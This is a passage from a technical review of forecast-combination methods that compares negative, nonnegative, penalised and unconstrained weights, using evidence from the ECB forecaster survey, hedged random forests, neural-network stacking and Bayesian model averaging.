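The best threshold gives an MSFE of 1.123, compared with 1.107 for the true best weight. Using the earlier formula for how much an error in the weight raises the MSFE, we estimate that trimming at zero gives about 1.25, the same as using the better forecast alone, and that not trimming gives about 1.13. Trimming at zero is therefore much worse here than either alternative, but the best threshold is only about half a percent better than leaving the weight free.

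Results for other values of φ follow the size of the best weight:

- With φ = 0 the best weight is zero, and so is the best threshold.
- With φ = −0.1 or −0.9 the best weight is −0.10 or −0.05. Trimming at zero beats not trimming, but a slightly negative threshold is better still.
- For values of φ from −0.8 to −0.2 the best weight lies between −0.12 and −0.29, and trimming at zero is worse than not trimming.

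The simulation's setup favours negative weights, since the two forecasts are quite different and one is clearly worse. With φ = −0.5 their errors have a correlation of 0.78, so 30 observations are enough to estimate the weight fairly well. The simulation is less informative about near-duplicates, whose weights are much harder to estimate. Radchenko and colleagues also add a third forecast, the value from two periods before the last, and apply the L1 limit. The best threshold is still not zero, but the MSFE now has more than one local minimum as the limit changes, so a search that stops at the first one may miss the best value.

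### The European Central Bank survey

The main empirical test uses the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has asked about 100 forecasters each quarter since 1999 to predict euro-area inflation, unemployment and real GDP growth. Radchenko and colleagues combine the one- and two-year-ahead forecasts. They drop forecasters who responded in fewer than 24 quarters, and evaluate the combinations over 16 quarters starting in the second quarter of 2014, re-estimating the weights each time.

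Their first argument for negative weights is that the outcome often fell outside the range of the individual forecasts. For one-year forecasts, this happened in 83% of quarters for growth, 43% for inflation and 37% for unemployment. For two-year forecasts, the figures were 81%, 51% and 43%. In those quarters, no nonnegative weights that sum to one could have matched the outcome.

An outcome outside the range of the forecasts is weaker evidence for negative weights than it looks, because a recession that nobody foresees has the same effect, and such a shared shock gives no reason to use them. If the argument were right, negative weights should help most with growth and least with unemployment, but the results are closer to the reverse.

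The free weights are extreme. They range from −30.1 to 25.5 for two-year growth forecasts, and in all six cases at least 40% are negative. This is unsurprising with many forecasters and only 58 quarters of data at the start. Many forecasters also skipped quarters, so Radchenko and colleagues had to estimate each covariance from the quarters both forecasters covered. They set the covariance to zero where there were none, then adjusted the matrix to make it a valid covariance matrix.

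The next table gives each combination's MSFE relative to equal weights, so a value below 1 is an improvement. The last three columns use the L1 method. The "chosen" column uses the limit picked from past data, and the final column uses the best of the fixed limits tried.

| Forecast | Free weights | Limit at zero | Chosen limit | Best fixed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, one year | 8.959 | 0.866 | 0.865 | 0.866 |
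| Growth, one year | 0.874 | 0.893 | 0.884 | 0.751 |
| Unemployment, one year | 1.065 | 0.695 | 0.457 | 0.198 |
| Inflation, two years | 3.814 | 0.902 | 0.907 | 0.902 |
| Growth, two years | 5.339 | 0.810 | 0.781 | 0.536 |
| Unemployment, two years | 4.625 | 0.976 | 0.866 | 0.474 |

Much of the improvement over equal weights, and for inflation all of it, comes from estimating nonnegative weights, even without allowing negative weights. Radchenko and colleagues report gains of more than 10% for inflation, but nonnegative weights already achieve those gains at the one-year horizon.

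Relaxing the limit clearly improves one-year unemployment forecasts, lowering their MSFE by a further 34%. At two years, the MSFE falls by 11% for unemployment and 4% for growth. In the other three cases, the difference is about 1% or less. The results are similar for the average absolute error. For one-year unemployment forecasts, this error relative to equal weights is 0.663 with the chosen limit and 0.815 with the limit at zero.

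Nobody could have known the limits in the final column in advance. Radchenko and colleagues write that the chosen threshold does almost as well as the best fixed one. That seems overstated for the L1 method, given the gap between 0.457 and 0.198 for one-year unemployment and between 0.781 and 0.536 for two-year growth. They also note that a poorly chosen threshold can do much worse than equal weights.

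Relaxing the floor imposed during estimation helps little. With a floor chosen from past data, the relative MSFE for one-year unemployment is 0.703, slightly worse than the 0.695 with a floor of zero. A fixed floor of −0.5 raises the relative MSFE for one-year inflation from 0.865 to 2.005, whereas the L1 method at the same setting gives 0.896. With so many forecasters, a floor of −0.5 on each weight allows a very large total negative weight. The three methods that trim weights after estimation also do poorly for inflation, with one-year MSFEs 16% to 24% above that of equal weights when their thresholds are chosen from past data.

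The sample's 16 quarters contain only about four separate one-year periods, or two separate two-year periods, because forecasts made in consecutive quarters cover mostly the same months. Euro-area unemployment also fell throughout this time. If some forecasters were persistently slow to recognise the decline, negative weights on them would have helped quarter after quarter, and the large gain for unemployment may come from a single episode.

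Radchenko and colleagues test whether each combination differs significantly from equal weights, but not whether a negative threshold differs significantly from a threshold of zero, which is the comparison that matters for their proposal. The one-year unemployment result is significantly better than equal weights, but the two-year result is not. They also derive the approximate large-sample distribution of the L1 weights, so the weights themselves can be tested. With the chosen limit, the weights for one-year growth differ significantly from equal weights in only one of the 16 quarters. The most is six quarters, for both growth and unemployment at two years.

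Hsiao's (2019) master's thesis, *Forecast Combination with Truncation of the Negative Weights*, which Wendun Wang supervised, tested an earlier version of the idea on the same survey. Limited negative weights beat both equal and nonnegative weights in five of six cases, over an evaluation period that started in 2016. This is encouraging, but it does not independently confirm the later study, because the two studies' evaluation quarters overlap.

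The US survey gives some reason for caution, because its forecasters have similar error variances, which makes negative weights less likely to help. Elliott and Liao find that the variances are usually similar even after removing the effect of unforeseeable shocks. But some pairs of forecasters still had very high correlations, so negative weights remain possible.

### Negative weights in random forests

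No one seems to have directly replicated the survey results yet. In 2025 Zou and colleagues still called Radchenko and colleagues' work a notable exception in a literature that rarely discusses the choice of constraints. Zou and colleagues' own comparison does not include a negative floor or an L1 limit. The best further evidence comes from random forests. A random forest grows several hundred regression trees, each on a random sample of the data and with random subsets of the variables, and predicts the simple average of their predictions, so it is an equal-weights combination of many similar forecasts.

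*Hedging Forecast Combinations With an Application to the Random Forest* (Beck, Kozbur and Wolf, 2023) replaced the forest's simple average of its trees with weights that sum to one and have a limit on the sum of their absolute values (an L1 limit). The weights minimised the squared bias plus the variance of the combined error, using a covariance matrix estimated by shrinkage. The tests used 500 trees and 14 datasets without a time order, with training samples of 200 to 5,000 cases.

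With a limit of 2, the weighted forest was clearly more accurate than the ordinary one overall. Its root mean squared error (the square root of the MSFE) was at most 6% higher on one dataset, and more than 25% lower on two others for all but the smallest training samples.

Beck and colleagues also varied the limit, so their study tests the nonnegativity constraint more directly than the survey does. Limits of 1.5, 2 and 2.5 gave almost the same accuracy, and all three did better than a limit of 1, which permits only nonnegative weights. Weights with no limit did worst, though they still beat the ordinary forest overall. The limit mattered more when the study used the ordinary sample covariance matrix instead of the shrinkage estimate. In that case, 1.5 seemed to be the best limit, and weights with no limit did very badly when the number of training cases was close to the number of trees.

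It is a little surprising that this worked, because they estimated the covariances from the same data they used to grow the trees, which stacking is designed to avoid. They argue that the weights depend only on the relative sizes of the errors, so the weights do not change if overfitting shrinks all the errors by the same factor. This is plausible for trees that all grow in the same way, but the assumption would not be safe for a mixture of simple and complex models.

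When Beck and colleagues turned to time series, they could not beat the ordinary random forest overall. They suggested that the covariances are harder to estimate from time series and may change over time, so past errors are a poor guide to the best weights.

Beck and Wolf (2026), in *Forecasting inflation with the hedged random forest*, addressed this problem by giving more weight to recent errors. Each month's errors counted 15% less than the next month's, so the last 12 months received about 86% of the total weight. They then shrank the estimates to stabilize them. They forecast four measures of US inflation and two of Swiss inflation, one to 12 months ahead, from January 1990 to March 2025. Averaged over the horizons, the root mean squared error was 3.2 to 8.2% lower than the ordinary forest's, a reduction of about 6 to 16% in the MSFE. With the estimators that had worked for data without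 a time order, the average result ranged from 1.4% better to 2.7% worse.

This is a much longer test than the 16 quarters of the European survey, but it does not show that negative weights were responsible for the gain. Beck and Wolf compare their forest with equal weights and do not report results with nonnegative weights. For US headline consumer prices, the negative weights typically added up to about −0.25 and never reached the −0.5 that the L1 limit of 2 allows. The limit therefore had no effect on that series, and shrinking the covariance matrix was enough to keep the weights moderate.

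## Replacing the constraint with a penalty or with fewer components

A floor of zero raises an estimated weight of −0.01 to zero and leaves an estimate of 0.01 alone, although forty quarters of data are hardly enough to distinguish the two. A penalty has no such cutoff and adjusts every estimate, with stronger adjustments where past forecasts contain little information about the weights.

Michael LeBlanc and Robert Tibshirani discussed how to regularise stacking weights in *Combining estimates in regression and classification*, a 1993 technical report that became a journal article in 1996. According to Merz and Pazzani, in *Combining Neural Network Regression Estimates with Regularized Linear Weights*, LeBlanc and Tibshirani proposed three methods: shrink the weights towards $1/K$, make them sum to one, or make them nonnegative. Shrinkage allows any weights but penalises weights that are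 far from equal.

### Shrinking towards equal weights

The usual version is a ridge penalty, which adds the squared distance from equal weights to the squared error:

$$\min_w \sum_t \Big(y_t - \sum_k w_k f_{kt}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_k \Big(w_k - \frac1K\Big)^2.$$

With $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary least squares, and as $\lambda$ grows the solution approaches the simple average. Diebold and Shin (2018), in *Machine Learning for Regularized Survey Forecast Combination*, call it egalitarian ridge. Standard software can fit it, because an ordinary ridge regression of the simple average's error on the forecasts gives the deviations $w_k - 1/K$.

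For two forecasts with weights $w$ and $1-w$, the penalty is $2\lambda(w - \tfrac12)^2$. Let $D = \sum_t (f_{1t} - f_{2t})^2$ be the total squared gap between the forecasts, and let $\hat w$ be the least-squares weight. The squared error is a constant plus $D(w-\hat w)^2$, so setting the derivative to zero gives

$$w_\lambda - \tfrac12 = \frac{D}{D + 2\lambda}\,\big(\hat w - \tfrac12\big).$$

In the running example, with a correlation of 0.95 and 40 periods, $D$ is about $40 \times 0.1 = 4$. A penalty of $\lambda = 2$ halves the deviation from 0.5, and $\lambda = 4$ cuts it to a third. Halving the deviation cuts the variance of the weight to a quarter, from 0.244 to 0.061, and reduces the MSFE added by estimating the weight from 0.024 to 0.006. At a correlation of 0.5, $D$ is 40, and $\lambda = 2$ leaves 91% of the deviation.

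The penalty also has a Bayesian interpretation. Suppose a forecaster's prior belief is that the weight is normally distributed around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.49. The least-squares estimate is equally uncertain, so the forecaster should choose the weight halfway between 0.5 and that estimate, which is the weight $\lambda = 2$ gives. Diebold and Pauly (1990) used this Bayesian approach to shrink combination weights towards equality.

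The next table gives the MSFE with 40 periods when forecast 1 is less accurate than forecast 2, treating $D$ as fixed.

| $\sigma_1$ | Best weight on forecast 1 | Simple average | $\lambda = 10$ | $\lambda = 2$ | No penalty | Nonnegative weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.975 | 0.976 | 0.981 | 0.999 | 0.988 |
| 1.05 | 0.02 | 1.024 | 1.017 | 1.012 | 1.025 | 1.012 |
| 1.10 | −0.38 | 1.075 | 1.044 | 1.009 | 1.008 | 1.007 |
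| 1.20 | −0.88 | 1.180 | 1.052 | 0.931 | 0.899 | 1.000 |

The mild penalty does about as well as nonnegative weights in the middle two rows and better in the other two, since it still permits a negative weight when the evidence for one is strong. The heavier penalty is nearly ideal in the first row but clearly worse than the constraint in the last two. How well a penalty compares with the nonnegativity constraint therefore depends on choosing $\lambda$ sensibly, while the constraint has no tuning parameter.

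For two forecasts, the best penalty works out as

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\sigma_c^2}{\sum_k (w_k^* - 1/K)^2},$$

the error variance of the best combination divided by the squared distance of the best weights from equality. It is infinite in the first row, then 2.2, 0.64 and 0.23. This is less circular than the best negative floor, which equals the best weight itself, because the forecaster only has to guess how far from equal the weights are and not in which direction. But it is still a guess about an unknown quantity.

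### Which combinations of weights the penalty shrinks

Ordinary ridge regression shrinks the weights towards zero. This matters less than one would expect when the forecasts are similar, even though a combination whose weights are all near zero predicts a value near zero.

Take two forecasts with mean zero, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.95, again with 40 periods. The matrix $F'F$, which measures how much the record reveals about the weights, has one eigenvalue of 78 for the direction in which both weights rise together, and one of 2 for the direction in which one rises and the other falls. Ridge multiplies the estimate in each direction by

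$$\frac{\text{eigenvalue}}{\text{eigenvalue} + \lambda}.$$

A penalty of $\lambda = 2$ lowers the sum of the weights by 2.5% and halves the difference between them, so at this setting shrinking the weights towards zero mostly makes them more equal. The sum falls substantially only with a heavy penalty, such as $\lambda = 200$, which would reduce it to 28% of its unpenalized estimate.

*CORE-STACK+* (2026), a paper on stacking, writes out the trade-off for any number of models. If $\ell_i$ are the eigenvalues of $F'F/N$, $\beta_i$ the best weights in the corresponding directions and $\lambda$ the penalty per observation, the formula is

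$$\sum_i \frac{\lambda^2 \beta_i^2}{(\ell_i + \lambda)^2} + \sum_i \frac{\sigma^2 \ell_i}{N(\ell_i + \lambda)^2}.$$

The first sum is the squared bias and the second is the variance. The paper calls the total "excess risk", but as written it is the expected squared error of the weights. Multiplying each term by $\ell_i$ gives the MSFE that these errors add. With no penalty, the eigenvalues then cancel and every direction contributes $\sigma^2/N$, so the MSFE added by estimating the weights does not depend on the correlation.

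The paper also derives a formula for the best penalty, which is the largest eigenvalue divided by a signal-to-noise ratio. The formula is meant to replace the search over many penalty values, but the forecaster still has to estimate the ratio.

### Keeping only some of the components

Ridge shrinks each direction gradually, but one can instead keep some directions in full and drop the rest. Merz and Pazzani proposed this in 1996 for combining neural networks, where near-duplicates are the norm because people often train the same network many times from different random starting points.

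Merz and Pazzani were responding to Perrone and Cooper's *When Networks Disagree* (1992), which rederived, for neural networks, the simple average and the variance-minimising weights that sum to one. Perrone and Cooper saw that near-duplicate networks make the matrix inverse used to compute these weights unstable, and advised discarding some of them. In their own test, on handwritten characters, they avoided the problem by treating the networks' errors as uncorrelated, as Bates and Granger's cruder method does. Merz and Pazzani objected that comparing networks in pairs can miss a network that is a linear combination of several others, and that a discarded network may have contained useful information.

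Their method, PCR*, is a form of principal components regression:

1. Collect every network's predictions for the training data and compute their covariance matrix. Its principal components are weighted sums of the networks' predictions, uncorrelated with one another and ordered by how much variance each accounts for.
2. Choose the number of components to keep, $k$, by ten-fold cross-validation.
3. Regress the outcomes on the first $k$ components by ordinary least squares.
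4. Write each component out in terms of the original networks and collect the coefficients, which gives one weight per network.

For the two similar forecasts above, the first component is proportional to their average and the second to the difference between them. Keeping one component gives equal weights, and keeping both gives ordinary regression. With many networks, the first component reflects what their predictions have in common, so it weights them almost equally, and each further component allows finer distinctions among them. Merz and Pazzani say the one-component weights satisfy all three of LeBlanc and Tibshirani's restrictions. Step 3 does not force these weights to sum to one, but their sum will be close to one when the networks predict well.

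They tested the method on three datasets, randomly splitting each one 20 times into 70% training and 30% test data. Each test used 10 or 50 networks that differed only in their starting values. The table gives the average error on the test data.

| Method | Bodyfat, 10 | Cpu, 10 | Housing, 10 | Bodyfat, 50 | Cpu, 50 | Housing, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 1.03 | 38.6 | 2.79 | 1.04 | 38.6 | 2.77 |
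| Weights sum to one | 1.02 | 46.6 | 2.72 | 0.86 | 227.5 | 2.57 |
| Ordinary regression | 1.02 | 44.9 | 2.72 | 3.09 | 238.0 | 6.44 |
| Ridge | 1.02 | 44.8 | 2.72 | 0.83 | 191.0 | 2.55 |
| First component only | 1.04 | 39.0 | 2.78 | 1.05 | 39.0 | 2.76 |
| All components | 1.02 | 44.8 | 2.72 | 0.85 | 249.9 | 2.57 |
| PCR* | 0.99 | 40.3 | 2.70 | 0.79 | 40.8 | 2.56 |

PCR* was the only method never significantly worse than the best one on any dataset. It stayed near the simple average on the cpu data. On the other two datasets it moved away from the simple average and improved on it, by about a quarter on bodyfat with 50 networks.

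The sixfold rise in error on the cpu data is too large to be ordinary estimation error. Each regression estimated 50 free weights from about 146 of the dataset's 209 computers, which should raise the typical error by about a quarter. The likely reason is that Merz and Pazzani fitted the weights to predictions for the same cases they had used to train the networks, which stacking avoids. Networks that nearly agree on their training data can disagree much more on new cases, and large offsetting weights then magnify that disagreement.

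Two other entries are odd. Regression on all the components should be equivalent to ordinary regression, as Merz and Pazzani note, yet with 50 networks the errors on bodyfat are 0.85 and 3.09. A plausible cause is numerical error in inverting a nearly singular matrix, in which case ordinary regression's poor performance is partly due to the computation rather than the statistical method. Ridge's error of 191.0 on the cpu data must come from a very small penalty, since a larger one would have made the weights nearly equal.

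Merz and Pazzani also left out the obvious comparison, the stacking methods of Breiman and of LeBlanc and Tibshirani, because these would have required training many more networks. Their table therefore has no results for nonnegative weights. They reported much the same conclusions in a longer journal version, *A Principal Components Approach to Combining Regression Estimates* (1999).

Thirty years later, the case for extra components looks weaker, at least in macroeconomics. In *Improving the Simple Average Combined Forecast via Factor-Adjusted Regularization*, Lee and Lee (2026) combined 119 single-predictor forecasts of each of five monthly US series, using 480 months to estimate the weights and 120 to test them. They treated the simple average as the first common component and tried adding one or two more, which gave no improvement overall. For unemployment one month ahead, one of their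 methods had an MSFE 12% below that of the simple average. Its MSFE rose to 8% above the simple average's when they added ordinary principal components, and to 1% above when they added components selected for their correlation with the outcome. Lee and Lee suggest that the average already captures the main thing the forecasts share, and that estimating further components loses more accuracy than it gains.

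### Lasso penalties

A lasso penalty uses the sum of the absolute weights, the quantity that the L1 limit caps, instead of the sum of their squares. Diebold and Shin's egalitarian lasso centres this penalty on equal weights, replacing the ridge term with $\lambda\sum_k |w_k - 1/K|$. Ridge removes a fixed share of each deviation from equality. In the two-forecast example, egalitarian lasso moves the weight towards 0.5 by a fixed distance, $\lambda/D$, and stops if it reaches 0.5. With $\lambda = 1$ the distance is 0.25, so an estimate of 0.9 becomes 0.65, and any estimate between 0.25 and 0.75 becomes exactly 0.5.

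Diebold and Shin were not satisfied with either penalty, because neither drops a useless forecaster. Ordinary lasso does, but it also shrinks the remaining weights towards zero. Their partially egalitarian lasso first runs an ordinary lasso to choose $k$ of the $K$ forecasts, and then shrinks the weights on those $k$ towards $1/k$. Combining the two steps would be neater, but the second penalty depends on how many weights are nonzero, so the function to be minimised jumps whenever a weight reaches zero.

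They tested these methods over 65 quarters on one-year forecasts of euro-area growth by the 23 forecasters who replied most often to the European Central Bank's survey. They estimated the weights from the previous 20 quarters, so there were more forecasters than observations and ordinary regression was impossible.

| Method | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Simple average | 1.50 |
| Ridge, towards zero | 1.51 |
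| Lasso, towards zero | 1.52 |
| Egalitarian ridge | 1.50 |
| Egalitarian lasso | 1.50 |
| Partially egalitarian lasso | 1.40 |
| Best individual forecaster | 1.40 |

These figures use the penalty that did best in the test period, which nobody could have known beforehand. Even so, the egalitarian methods only matched the simple average, because the best penalty was so heavy that it reproduced that average. Partially egalitarian lasso, which kept about three forecasters and averaged them equally, lowered the MSFE by 13%.

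The forecaster ranked 22nd of 23 for accuracy was still selected in 25 of the 65 quarters. This makes sense because a poor forecaster whose errors offset the others' can improve a combination more than a second good one.

Diebold and Shin then looked for rules that a forecaster could have used at the time. When they used the lasso to select up to six forecasters and past performance to set the number, the root mean squared error was 1.47, so most of the gain disappeared. Picking whichever average of up to six forecasters had done best over the last 20 quarters gave 1.44. Also using past performance to set the window length gave 1.38, better than the best individual forecaster. But none of these differences from the simple average is statistically significant at the 10% level, and a researcher who tries many rules on 65 overlapping quarters will probably find one that looks good.

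Lee and Lee's comparison is a harder test of the egalitarian penalties because it covers five series at three horizons, but its 480 months of data also give the penalties a better opportunity. Unpenalized regression on all 119 forecasts had an MSFE 14% to 106% above that of the simple average. Under stable conditions, estimation error would explain an excess of about 33%. The excess was larger in 13 of the 15 cases, so the best weights probably changed over the 40 years.

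Egalitarian ridge beat the average in 10 of the 15 cases, and its relative MSFE ranged from 0.875 to 1.029. Egalitarian lasso beat it in 7, with a range from 0.861 to 1.134. Their largest gains were similar, but ridge's largest loss was much smaller. Both improved on the average for unemployment at every horizon.

Lee and Lee's own method can also be used to check the sum-to-one constraint. It starts from the simple average and adds multiples of each forecast's deviation from it. The deviations sum to zero, so the implied weights sum to one whatever the multiples are. With a ridge penalty, this version had a higher MSFE than egalitarian ridge, which leaves the sum free, in 10 of the 15 cases. The difference never exceeded 6 percentage points.

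Egalitarian penalties have also been applied to forecasts of totals and their parts. A retailer can forecast bottled-water sales in one store directly, or forecast the store's total sales and subtract the forecasts for everything else. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation*, prove that the standard way of making such forecasts add up is equivalent to a separate Bates–Granger combination of these candidates for each product. Each combination therefore has the usual problem of estimating weights, and they offer an egalitarian penalty as one remedy. They report encouraging results on electricity generation and labour-force data.

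### Penalties inside the simplex

A forecaster can keep the simplex constraint and add a penalty to it. The choice of penalty matters here in a way that is easy to overlook. If the weights are nonnegative and sum to one, then

$$\sum_k |w_k| = \sum_k w_k = 1,$$

so an ordinary lasso penalty is the same for every permitted set of weights and does nothing. Diebold, Shin and Zhang (2022), in *On the Aggregation of Probability Assessments*, describe the simplex as a special case of lasso for this reason, one that fixes the strength of the penalty in advance. A ridge penalty does have an effect, because

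$$\sum_k w_k^2 = \sum_k \Big(w_k - \frac1K\Big)^2 + \frac1K$$

whenever the weights sum to one. Shrinking towards zero and shrinking towards equality are then the same thing. Egalitarian lasso also still works, since the distance from $1/K$ varies within the simplex.

The simplex constraint tends to give most forecasts zero weight, and the ridge penalty counteracts this by moving those weights away from zero. In the two-forecast example with equally good forecasts, a penalty of $\lambda = 2$ cuts the share of estimated weights outside $[0, 1]$ from 31% to about 4%, so the nonnegativity constraint rarely binds.

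Taylor and Wang (2025), in *Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall*, tested the combination on 90 methods for forecasting stock-market risk. Value-at-risk is the daily return that an index should fall below on only 2.5% of days, and expected shortfall is the average return on those days. Both describe the tail of the return distribution rather than its mean, but the problem of estimating many weights is the same. They used one set of simplex weights for value-at-risk and another for the gap between the two measures, which makes 178 free weights.

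Accuracy is the percentage improvement over a simple benchmark, averaged over six stock indices and five scoring rules in a 1,800-day test. The table compares the simple average, simplex weights, and simplex weights with a ridge penalty. The number of days in the table is the length of the record used to estimate both the individual methods and the weights.

| Methods combined | Average, 1,800 days | Simplex, 1,800 days | Simplex and ridge, 1,800 days | Average, 900 days | Simplex, 900 days | Simplex and ridge, 900 days |
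|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 14.1 | 14.5 | 14.3 | 15.0 | 15.7 | 15.2 |
| 27 | 13.8 | 14.6 | 14.2 | 15.5 | 16.2 | 16.5 |
| 14 | 14.0 | 14.9 | 14.4 | 15.7 | 16.4 | 16.6 |
| 6 | 13.6 | 14.9 | 14.6 | 15.2 | 17.3 | 17.1 |

The ridge penalty raised the score in only two of the eight comparisons, both with the shorter record. With 1,800 days, the penalised weights fall between the simple average and the plain simplex weights, as expected if the penalty pulled towards a target worse than the starting point. The penalty looks slightly better when the methods are ranked separately for each index and scoring rule, improving the average rank in four of the eight cases, including both with all 90 methods.

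The choice of $\lambda$ may be part of the problem. Taylor and Wang chose it by testing candidates on the last quarter of each record. Returns should fall below the 2.5% value-at-risk about 11 times in 450 days and about six times in 225 days, so the choice depends on very few informative days. Still, simplex weights alone performed surprisingly well with 178 free weights to estimate.

Other studies keep the weights nonnegative but don't require them to sum to one. *Remote Sensing-Based Hybrid Statistical and Machine Learning Ensemble Modeling of Yellowfin Tuna* (2026) stacks five models of tuna catches with nonnegative weights, a constant and an ordinary ridge penalty, on the grounds that the constant makes a sum of one unnecessary. Without that requirement, the penalty pulls the weights towards zero, and as the weights shrink, the constant moves the prediction towards the average catch.

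### Priors on the weights

Nonnegative weights that sum to one look like probabilities, so it is natural to put a prior distribution on them. The standard choice is the Dirichlet distribution, whose density is proportional to $\prod_k w_k^{a-1}$ in its symmetric form. Finding the most probable weights given the data then means adding the penalty

$$-(a-1)\sum_k \log w_k$$

to the negative log-likelihood. Diebold and colleagues derive this for combining whole probability distributions, and the algebra is the same for point forecasts with normal errors. If $a = 1$, the penalty vanishes and only the simplex constraint remains. If $a$ is above one, the penalty pulls towards equal weights, and because $-\log w_k$ grows without limit as $w_k$ approaches zero, no forecast ever gets a weight of exactly zero. If $a$ is below one, the prior favours the corners of the simplex, where a few forecasts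 get nearly everything.

The next table shows what each method does to an unrestricted estimate in the example with $D = 4$.

| Unrestricted estimate | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.20 | 1.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Egalitarian ridge, $\lambda = 2$ | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 1.15 |
| Egalitarian lasso, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 1.55 |
| Simplex and ridge, $\lambda = 2$ | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
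| Dirichlet prior, $a = 2$ | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.81 |

The Dirichlet prior discourages extreme weight estimates the most, and egalitarian lasso the least. Egalitarian lasso sets small deviations from equal weights to zero but still allows a weight of 1.55.

Yang and Dunson (2014), in *Minimax Optimal Bayesian Aggregation*, use Dirichlet priors for weights on the simplex and for general linear weights. They prove that if the truth is such a combination of the models, their method is minimax optimal, meaning that no method's worst-case error shrinks faster as data grow. The method also adapts when many models should get zero weight, without a penalty to tune. If the truth lies outside every combination of the models, the theory suggests that the estimate approaches the best available combination at the same rate. Because these results only concern how fast errors shrink, they don't show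 how the method would compare with a simple average on 40 quarters of data.

### Weights of unit length

Hsiao and Wan (2014), in *Is there an optimal forecast combination?*, replace the sum-to-one constraint with the requirement that the squared weights sum to one. With two forecasts, the permitted weights form a circle around the origin. They minimise the average square of the weighted sum of the errors, $\sum_k w_k e_k$, and the solution is the eigenvector for the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of average squares and products of the errors.

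Zou and colleagues explain that regression treats only the outcome as uncertain, whereas this approach treats the outcome and the forecasts alike. Hsiao and Wan therefore expect it to be less sensitive to unusual outcomes and less prone to extreme weights. It usually gives every forecast some weight, but the combination is generally biased even when the individual forecasts are unbiased.

The bias can be severe when forecasts are similar. If two forecasts are equally good and their errors have a correlation of 0.95, the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue gives them weights of 0.71 and −0.71. The errors almost cancel, but the forecasts do too, so the combined forecast is close to zero. Ridge shrinks weights in this direction, and principal components regression drops it.

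Dividing the weights by their sum restores the level when the sum isn't zero, but it does not fix the method in the sales example. The eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue has weights of 0.83 and −0.55, which become 3 and −2 after rescaling and give an MSFE of 15.6. The other eigenvector gives weights of 0.4 and 0.6, with more weight on the worse forecast, and its MSFE is 1.98, compared with 1.85 for the simple average. When all the errors are positively correlated, only the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue has weights of a single sign, and for two forecasts it always gives more weight to the less accurate one. If every row of the matrix has the same sum, that eigenvector gives the simple average. Equal row sums are also Elliott's condition for equal weights to be optimal.

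Zou and colleagues also apply the unit-length rule to ordinary regression, where the solution looks like ridge regression:

$$w = (F'F + \nu I)^{-1}F'y,$$

with $\nu$ set so that the weights have length one. The resemblance is misleading. Equal weights have a length of only $1/\sqrt K$, so the rule often has to lengthen the weights, which requires a negative $\nu$. A negative penalty magnifies the poorly determined directions instead of shrinking them. With two forecasts, the circle meets the sum-to-one line only at (1, 0) and (0, 1), so a regression whose weights should sum to about one ends up near a single forecast. In the sales example, the free weights of 0.52 and 0.50 become 0.04 and 1.00.

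## Dropping the constraints altogether

Some statisticians would let stacking weights take any values. Le and Clarke argue explicitly against constraining them. Yao and colleagues credit the suggestion to Clarke's earlier 2003 paper, but he doesn't make it there. His results are still relevant, because he compares Bayesian model averaging with four versions of stacking that differ in their constraints.

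### When no model on the list is right

Clarke separates two kinds of uncertainty. An analyst may not know which of the candidate models produced the data. It is also possible that none of them did, because they all lack a relevant variable or have the wrong functional form. Clarke calls the gap between the candidate models and the true process model approximation error.

Bayesian model averaging (BMA) deals well with uncertainty about which of the listed models is true. It weights each model by its posterior probability, the probability that the model is true given the data, so the weights are nonnegative and sum to one. If no listed model is true, the weight still tends to concentrate on the one closest to the truth as data accumulate, even when a mixture would predict better.

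Clarke's opening example has three models, each with a constant and three explanatory variables, numbered 1 to 3, 4 to 6 or 7 to 9. He generated 100 observations from four true processes and measured the expected squared error of the estimated coefficients. When the explanatory variables are independent with variance 1, this error equals the squared prediction error that better coefficients would remove.

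| Variables in the true process | BMA | Stacking |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.03 | 0.043 |
| 1, 2, 4, 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| 1, 2, 4, 10 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| 1, 2, 10, 11 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

BMA does best when the first model is true. In the other rows, the first model includes two of the four true variables, and BMA's error hardly changes, as we would expect if nearly all the weight goes to that model. Stacking does better when another model includes a missing variable.

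The third row also shows how a negative weight can help. The second model supplies variable 4, and the only useful term in the third model is its constant. Ignoring estimation error, the best weights are 1, 1 and −1. Adding the first two models combines their variables but counts the constant twice, and subtracting the third removes the extra constant. If the weights must be nonnegative and sum to one, the best are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, which remove only a third of the avoidable error. Clarke doesn't say which version of stacking this table uses.

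For the main experiments he held out a fifth of the data at a time and computed four sets of weights. The first is unrestricted and the second sums to one. Both can contain negative weights, which he calls "counterintuitive" and gives as his reason for adding two more sets. One trims the negative sum-to-one weights to zero and rescales the rest, and the other requires the weights to be nonnegative and sum to one during estimation. He comes closest to relaxing the constraint when he remarks that it is tempting to see stacking as a Bayesian average in which each weight has its own prior, so that the weights need not be probabilities.

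The next table gives the average error in five of his experiments, with 50 or 100 observations and randomly drawn coefficients.

| Models on the list | BMA | Free | Sum to one | Trimmed | Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 models, each with one of five true variables squared | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 4 models, each with a square or root replacing one of two true variables | 0.98 | 1.35 | 1.36 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
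| 6 models, each with three of six true terms and one false term | 1.61 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 1.21 | 1.03 |
| All 15 subsets of four variables, one of them true | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| The same 15, but the truth also has a square and a product | 2.66 | 3.04 | 3.03 | 3.05 | 2.66 |

In the third row, free weights have about half the error of simplex weights because, as the list shows, two of the six models contain all six true terms between them, with no overlap. Adding those two models reproduces the truth, with weights that sum to two. Simplex weights can only average the models, which shrinks every term.

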